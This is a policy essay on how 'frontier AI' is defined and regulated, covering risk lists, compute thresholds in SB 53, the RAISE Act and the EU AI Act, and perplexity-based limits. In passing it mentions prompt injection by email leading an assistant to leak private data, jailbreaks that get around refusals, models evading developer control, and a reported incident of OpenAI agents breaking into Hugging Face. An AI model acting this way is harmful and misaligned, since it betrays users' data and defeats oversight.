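A model's overall error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Nobody can test a model on everything it might be able to do. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A model's abilities also grow after release. Users found that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and developers can add a search engine or a calculator without changing the model.

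This is a problem for laws organised by use. Officials can write strict rules for AI in hospitals and power stations, but they can't tell which users to regulate if nobody knows that a model can help with a weapon. These laws also rely on providers of high-risk services to register, which a terrorist is unlikely to do.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model or prevent it from causing unintended harm. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an assistant reading the user's inbox to send the attacker private data. And some harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones. A company and a propagandist may ask for the same piece of persuasive writing, and the developer can't tell how either will use it.

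The proliferation problem comes from models costing far less to run than to train. In 2023, training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week other people had posted them online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from another OpenAI model. Google DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release may therefore be unable to withdraw the model.

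Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to start during development. They wanted risk assessments before release, outside experts to check them, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. They thought governments would need to enforce these standards, possibly by licensing developers.

This reasoning works without the word "frontier". Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* introduced a series on the same three problems under the name "advanced AI". The reasoning also applies to harms that are not catastrophes. A prejudice against older job applicants can go unnoticed in testing, survive the developer's attempts to remove it and spread with every copy of the model. The category excludes such a prejudice because its definition specifies "severe risks to public safety".

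### From a taskforce to a summit

Institutions adopted the name quickly. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It defined frontier models as large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The definition did not mention danger and, taken literally, covers only models that nobody has released yet. The guide to terminology observed that "frontier" was well received in Washington, where people remember Kennedy's "New Frontier", and that anyone who used the term after the Forum's launch might sound sympathetic to industry.

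The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The September announcement's definition of frontier AI closely followed the one in Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the white paper from July. The wording moved from a think tank's website to a government announcement in about two months. But the government said the new name reflected the team's existing focus, and the funding came before both.

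The UK government then invited other countries to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, again dropped danger from the definition and described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Officials could evidently write about ordinary social harms under the heading "frontier AI", because the paper covered bias and disruption of the labour market as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* even described the overarching risk as a loss of trust that would deprive people of AI's benefits.

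Ministers may not have spent much time on those harms. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but its passage on the "frontier" singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues complained that unforeseen capabilities and testing before release had taken up much of the discussion at the summit. They would have preferred to ask who decides when and where companies deploy these systems, and who benefits.

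### "Safety" becomes "security"

At the time of the summit, Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute with the same name. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that the institutes were doing useful work on real risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but that the word "safety" made many people think they were preoccupied with human extinction.

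In February 2025, just after an international AI summit in Paris, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope, since its founding plan had included tests of a model's effects on society.

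The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still evaluate models for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also oppose foreign rules the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

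The British body had gone through four names in under two years, using in turn the words "foundation", "frontier", "safety" and "security". After the last change it still worked on weapons and cyberattacks, as did the American centre. It no longer worked on bias, but ministers had explicitly excluded that from its remit, so the word "security" need not explain the removal. The American name change followed the arrival of a new president who disliked AI regulation. Elections explain the British change less easily, because the same government had been in office since July 2024.

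### The risks on the lists

Companies have also used the term "frontier AI" in their own documents. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Researchers now grade these frameworks, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The revision dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had tracked, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for loss of control. None of the three companies made discrimination, employment or the environment a category that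 could delay a release.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these models' providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the longer list they have to consider, which includes risks to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes.

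The longer list makes the EU code the broadest of the binding or semi-binding texts, but a provider must fully assess a risk on that list, such as discrimination, only if it first identifies it as a systemic risk. Cyber offence is on the shorter list, so a provider must assess it before deciding that it is irrelevant to its model.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, handles danger in another way. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "frontier model" is simply a foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Danger has moved into a separate term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one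 of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

If thousands of employers used a frontier model to rank job applicants and it marked down everyone over 50, the total loss of earnings might well exceed a billion dollars. This still wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under the Act, because there would be no single incident and the model would be doing none of the three things. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through every step would probably not qualify under the second item either, because the criminal is providing human oversight. Yet the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern.

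New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto it unless she could replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace much of it. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

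The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) defines catastrophic risk in California's words, including the phrase "theft by false pretense". The two states' rules differ elsewhere. For example, New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the other two, though it was the first to require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

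Because New York copied California's list of which risks count, the agreement between the two laws is weak evidence that legislators in the two states reached the same view independently.

The table compares the main lists. The third row covers the American executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order used the name "dual-use foundation model", and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the order's definition of it.

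| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation or disinformation | Discrimination, labour or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bias and labour |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Self-improvement | No | No |
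| EU code, July 2025 | Always assessed | Always assessed | Always assessed | Always assessed | If the provider identifies a systemic risk |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes | If without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |

Every list of frontier AI risks includes weapons and cyberattacks, and nearly all include loss of control in some form. Some also include manipulation. Most leave out discrimination, labour and the environment. The main exception, the British discussion paper, imposed no duties.

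One explanation is that the lists contain whatever gets worse as models improve. That would account for the absence of discrimination, since a small, mediocre model can be as prejudiced as a large one, but not for the absence of the environment or jobs. These laws pick out models by the size of their training runs, and the largest models take the most electricity to train. A more capable model can also presumably replace more workers. The European Parliament did include the environment when it wrote duties for "foundation models" in 2023.

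The drafters attached "public safety" and "catastrophic" to "frontier", and those words seem to have narrowed the range of risks considered more than "frontier" itself did. They describe a sudden disaster much better than a rising electricity bill or the slow loss of clerical work.

### Objections to "frontier AI"

When the British government published its summit agenda in October 2023, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, replied on Twitter that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". He wanted a conversation about people's actual hopes and fears, and he helped run a fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate.

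Nerlich's searches show that he was wrong about the coinage, but his complaint about influence doesn't depend on it. Of the white paper's first six authors, two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI published it on its site as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). Anderljung, Schuett and Trager accepted that readers might suspect a bias towards companies and called the suspicion "healthy". They also listed regulatory capture first among their open questions. The white paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which is some evidence against capture, but a large company may welcome licences that its smaller rivals can't afford.

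"Mostly imaginary" was a judgement on the models of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues broadly agreed with him about those models and wanted rules in place before more capable ones arrived. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends such planning against the charge that it feeds hype and distracts from present harms. He thinks it is legitimate as long as planners stay humble and keep to futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions.

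The best reply to Stilgoe is that a category can be narrow on purpose. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that frontier regulation should be "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes the same case for the laws that followed. She points out that discrimination and surveillance come under other rules, including Colorado's law on automated decisions and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. She wants to keep the two kinds of law separate so that "frontier" doesn't become a catch-all.

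California's legislation supports her argument. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in the same period as SB 53. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) also favored separate categories, arguing that a chatbot for children and a price-setting algorithm need different rules, and that policy should start with an accurate description of each harm.

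But this division of labour leaves a gap. Maldonado notes that the other laws govern how people use a system, while frontier laws govern how developers build a model. If a prejudice enters a model in training and reaches ten thousand employers, the flaw is in how the developer built the model, yet under her scheme discrimination laws would deal with it employer by employer. The developer is best placed to fix the flaw, but the frontier laws regulate it for other risks.

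The reply also holds only if attention to one risk doesn't reduce attention to another. Legislatures can pass a dozen laws in a session, but a summit lasts two days and a minister's time is limited, so Leslie and colleagues' complaint about lost attention is harder to answer than a complaint about the scope of a statute. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, renewed the objection in 2025 on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a debate between people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to destroy humanity, since both sides tend to skip the question of who is responsible for what.

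*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) calls for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether. The best evidence that this would change little is the executive order of October 2023, which used the term "dual-use foundation model" and still listed weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as its examples of risks. The EU code uses "systemic risk" and always requires an assessment of the same three, plus manipulation. These texts suggest that the list of risks would survive a change of terms, though dropping a term can still be worthwhile if it is misleading or offensive.

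Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier objected to the metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2024. They argue that Americans have long used the idea of a frontier as permission to take things. California's gold miners trespassed on public land and were allowed to keep their claims. On this view, AI companies take other people's writing much as the miners took water, and hope that the law won't catch up. Sanders and Schneier also mention Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing data for OpenAI, some of it extremely violent. Their underlying complaint is that a frontier seems to offer growth without losses, when in fact other people bear them.

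Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have put the word "frontier" into laws that impose new duties on the largest developers, keeping the white paper's use of the word as a warning. At least on paper, these laws contradict Sanders and Schneier's fear that the metaphor would weaken the case for regulation. But the problems they describe, such as low pay, unlicensed data and energy use, are almost exactly the ones missing from the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Sanders and Schneier may have been right about which problems the word would obscure, even if they were wrong to expect it to serve as a slogan against control.

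### The warnings came first

People were already worried about extreme risks when the white paper appeared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, five weeks before the white paper, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which does not contain the word "frontier".

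The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which employed one of the white paper's authors, introduced the paper in *Paper launch*. That announcement referred to experts who were already warning about novel weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control, and it acknowledged existing harms such as bias and misinformation. So the name "frontier AI" can't have started the concern about catastrophe, and the people who promoted the name hadn't forgotten the other harms.

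The term may still have helped in a more practical way. "Frontier model" refers to a small class of products made by a few rich companies, which legislators can regulate more easily than "the risk of extinction from AI". Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the rules to affect only a handful of developers and to place little or no burden on anyone else. That limited scope was politically attractive, and it would have been harder to promise under the name "foundation model", which also covers small models that students fine-tune on a laptop.

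California first tried to regulate the most advanced models with SB 1047, which had "Frontier" in its title but called the models it regulated "covered models". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Since both bills were about the most advanced models, the veto and the lighter duties explain more of SB 53's success than the change of label does.

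A category defined by the frontier can exclude models that later pose serious risks. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature says the law avoids burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

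## Training compute as the legal measure of a model, 2023 to 2026

Under California law, a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable, and its officials treat 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Legislators turned to numbers because developers can count operations, whereas it is hard to check whether a model fits a word like "frontier". Anyone who writes such a rule assumes that capability comes largely from the amount of training, and has to decide which training to count.

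### Counting the operations

An operation is one addition or multiplication. FLOP stands for "floating-point operations", after the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point. The thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, whether training takes a week or a year.

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

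GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 would exceed the lowest of the three thresholds, but its training used only about a thirtieth of 10²⁵ FLOP and a three-hundredth of 10²⁶.

The formula works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the answers it is trained on, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may discard most of them. If the law requires developers to count this computation, they have to count it separately.

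### One phrase under three names

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation model" twice, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes both definitions. The first describes a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own, covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations".

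The placeholder threshold determined who had to report to the government. It was based only on the amount of computation used in training, so a model could qualify without having dual uses or being a broad foundation for other applications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. The drafters evidently accepted that a small model could be dangerous if it had learned from the right data.

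President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California law still uses its wording for the compute threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 had used it to define a "covered model", and SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses it to define a "frontier model". The name changed twice while the threshold stayed the same, so the name can't have determined which models these texts covered.

SB 53 did account for capability added after the original training run. Its compute total includes that run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The executive order didn't mention these later steps, but when Biden signed it, post-training usually took so little compute, as it had for InstructGPT, that leaving it out hardly mattered.

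A developer can also make a capable model by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below 10²⁶, even if its teacher took well over 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, therefore covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. For other models, it required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The amendment of March 2026, which mostly adopted California's wording, kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

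### A lower number in Europe

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under one of the Act's recitals, this total includes compute used for anything the developer does to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits that description, although it is not among the examples. Distillation fits partly, because the teacher model's answers are synthetic data and the compute used to generate them should count. It is unclear from the recital whether some of the compute used to train the teacher should count too.

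*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that crossing the European threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under the American placeholder, reporting duties applied to every model above the threshold and to none below it, however dangerous.

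The Act sets no compute threshold for the wider category of general-purpose models. The Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines, which explain how it reads the Act but don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission described 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the usual formula for training compute, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach that threshold.

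The second condition matters because training compute doesn't measure how many tasks a model can do. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to turn speech into text. It is well above the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Threshold in FLOP | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Distillation |
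|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | In force | 10²⁵ for presumed high-impact capabilities | Counts | Fits the general wording | Counts | Not named |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Non-binding | 10²³ as a sign of a general-purpose model | As in the Act | As in the Act | As in the Act | As in the Act |
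| SB 53, California | In force | 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act, bill of June 2025 | Amended; takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶, with a cost above $100 million | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered above $5 million |

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) collected training compute estimates for nine well-known models. The two largest were 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5, so both models were above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶. They called the thresholds arbitrary, with no basis in outcomes or technical reality. The two governments were worried about much the same models, so the tenfold difference more likely reflects how many companies each wanted to regulate than any theory of capability.

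Gupta and colleagues also objected that such rules fail to account for data. They cited a model with 170 million parameters that scored 81.7 on a standard test of outlining objects in photographs, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The smaller model was specialized for this task, so the result is weak evidence against a threshold meant for general models. It better supports rules like the lower threshold for biological data, since a model specialized in a hazardous subject could be dangerous while too small for any general threshold to cover.

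### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most companies that train models start with a model someone else built. Under the AI Act, such a company can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens when its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of this, under the guidelines, is that the company used more than a third as much compute to modify the model as went into the original.

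If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company could use a third of that, 10²⁵ FLOP, to modify it without exceeding the one-third threshold. A new model trained with that much compute would be presumed high-impact. If the original model has 500 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, its developer trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, and the modifier could train it on another 3.3 trillion.

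A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, because developers tend to keep this secret. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so in this example a company that can't find out the original's compute reaches the cutoff with a third as much compute as one that can.

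A much smaller change can affect a model's behaviour broadly. Researchers have made models give harmful answers on many subjects by fine-tuning them on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example is 500 tokens long, one pass through them with the 500-billion-parameter model takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of what the one-third rule allows. The post-training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a more ordinary case, took about an eighteenth of the compute the rule would allow for GPT-3.

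The rule therefore measures how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. It would be a better guide if behaviour came mostly from the bulk of training and each later change took about as much compute as the learning it replaced. The Commission called its figure indicative, so it could still find that a modification using little compute was significant. But a company that has used a millionth of the limit is unlikely to expect to count as a provider.

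The Commission had a reason to set the threshold high. Thousands of small firms fine-tune models, and a rule based on broad changes in behaviour would require each firm to test for them before it knew whether it had any duties as a model provider. When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold.

Because the European threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it has the odd effect of letting a company do more to a more powerful model before becoming a provider. The vetoed SB 1047 had instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, together with a cost above $10 million. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the two compute thresholds are almost the same. For one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the Californian threshold would still have been 3 × 10²⁵, but the European one rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶.

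SB 53 has the opposite problem, because it adds the compute used in the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. Read literally, the law treats a company that downloads a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for an afternoon as having produced a frontier model. A court might well decide that the company did not "train" the model in the law's sense. Most of the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few hobbyists would face them.

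### Reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such "reasoning models" with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems, and the models do better when they can reason at greater length. Their capability therefore depends on the reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer, as well as on pretraining.

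None of the legal thresholds includes the compute used to run a model after training. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 10¹⁷ to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, so a customer can make a model more capable without changing the training compute its developer counted.

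In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that show the importance of reinforcement learning by comparing pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, with scores on an index of capability. In the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had improved mainly by making it larger, has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

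These figures don't show how much compute the reinforcement learning took. If it took a great deal, that would count under a rule like California's. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

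A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that McCandlish's total includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so omitting them does not explain the low figure. A reply there cautions that "most" does not mean all, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Even so, some models that would ordinarily be called frontier models do not meet SB 53's definition of the term.

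This is an example of what Maas described as governance misspecification. He described how export controls came to cover ordinary computers in the 1990s, as those computers grew powerful enough to pass a fixed threshold. The training compute threshold instead misses very capable models, because developers have learned to build them with less compute than it specifies.

### The case for a first filter

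Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that compute is easy to measure and verify, so companies can tell early whether they have duties and officials can tell whether companies have met them. A capability test, by contrast, needs a finished model, which someone may be able to steal or misuse before the results arrive.

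On this view, a threshold only has to pick out a short list of models worth examining, on which developers and officials can then run more expensive tests. Leaving a dangerous model off the list is a much more serious failure than including many harmless ones, because nobody is obliged to test a model that isn't listed.

The usual objection is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a rule built on layers of proxies can easily stop serving its purpose, especially if companies start to treat the threshold as a target. A developer using just under 10²⁶ operations to train a model has an incentive to stay below that threshold, and each year better algorithms reduce the capability it gives up by doing so.

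California legislators tried two corrections with opposite effects. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This clause addressed the problem McCandlish described, because it would have kept efficient later models covered. After complaints about innovation, the legislature replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. That would have made the problem worse, because as computing gets cheaper, even models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can fall below the cost requirement.

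Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. According to IT之家, he also said that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform, because they relied on 10²⁶ alone. He wants regulators to consider capabilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

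A tenfold reduction would bring in most of the models that the present threshold misses, but it would also include more harmless ones. The improvement probably wouldn't last, because if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually train comparable models with less than 10²⁵ operations. The argument for compute as a first filter is therefore sound only if someone can lower the threshold quickly. The Commission can do so under the AI Act, but SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is written into the statute.

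### A limit on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki holds that developers' many techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

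The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e to the power L. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

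OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, has a real advantage over compute because it reflects any part of that change caused by better algorithms, which a count of operations leaves out.

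Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once loss fell to about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He also expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. He therefore proposed "common limits", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles: limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity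 their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a figure for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A legal limit on perplexity would treat capability as a product of pretraining much more than the compute laws do. SB 53 counts the compute used in reinforcement learning toward its threshold, although that threshold, 10²⁶ operations, may be too high. A base model's perplexity is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that the perplexity of OpenAI's own models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the change to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's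 level would have allowed most of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's capability score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace, and perhaps slow it less, since a company that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers, but he thinks halving the pace may be worthwhile.

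Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but a developer could still deliberately make its model's score worse. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which can be arbitrarily capable but has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a Z.

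Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. He and Pachocki thus disagree about both where capability comes from and how to measure it.

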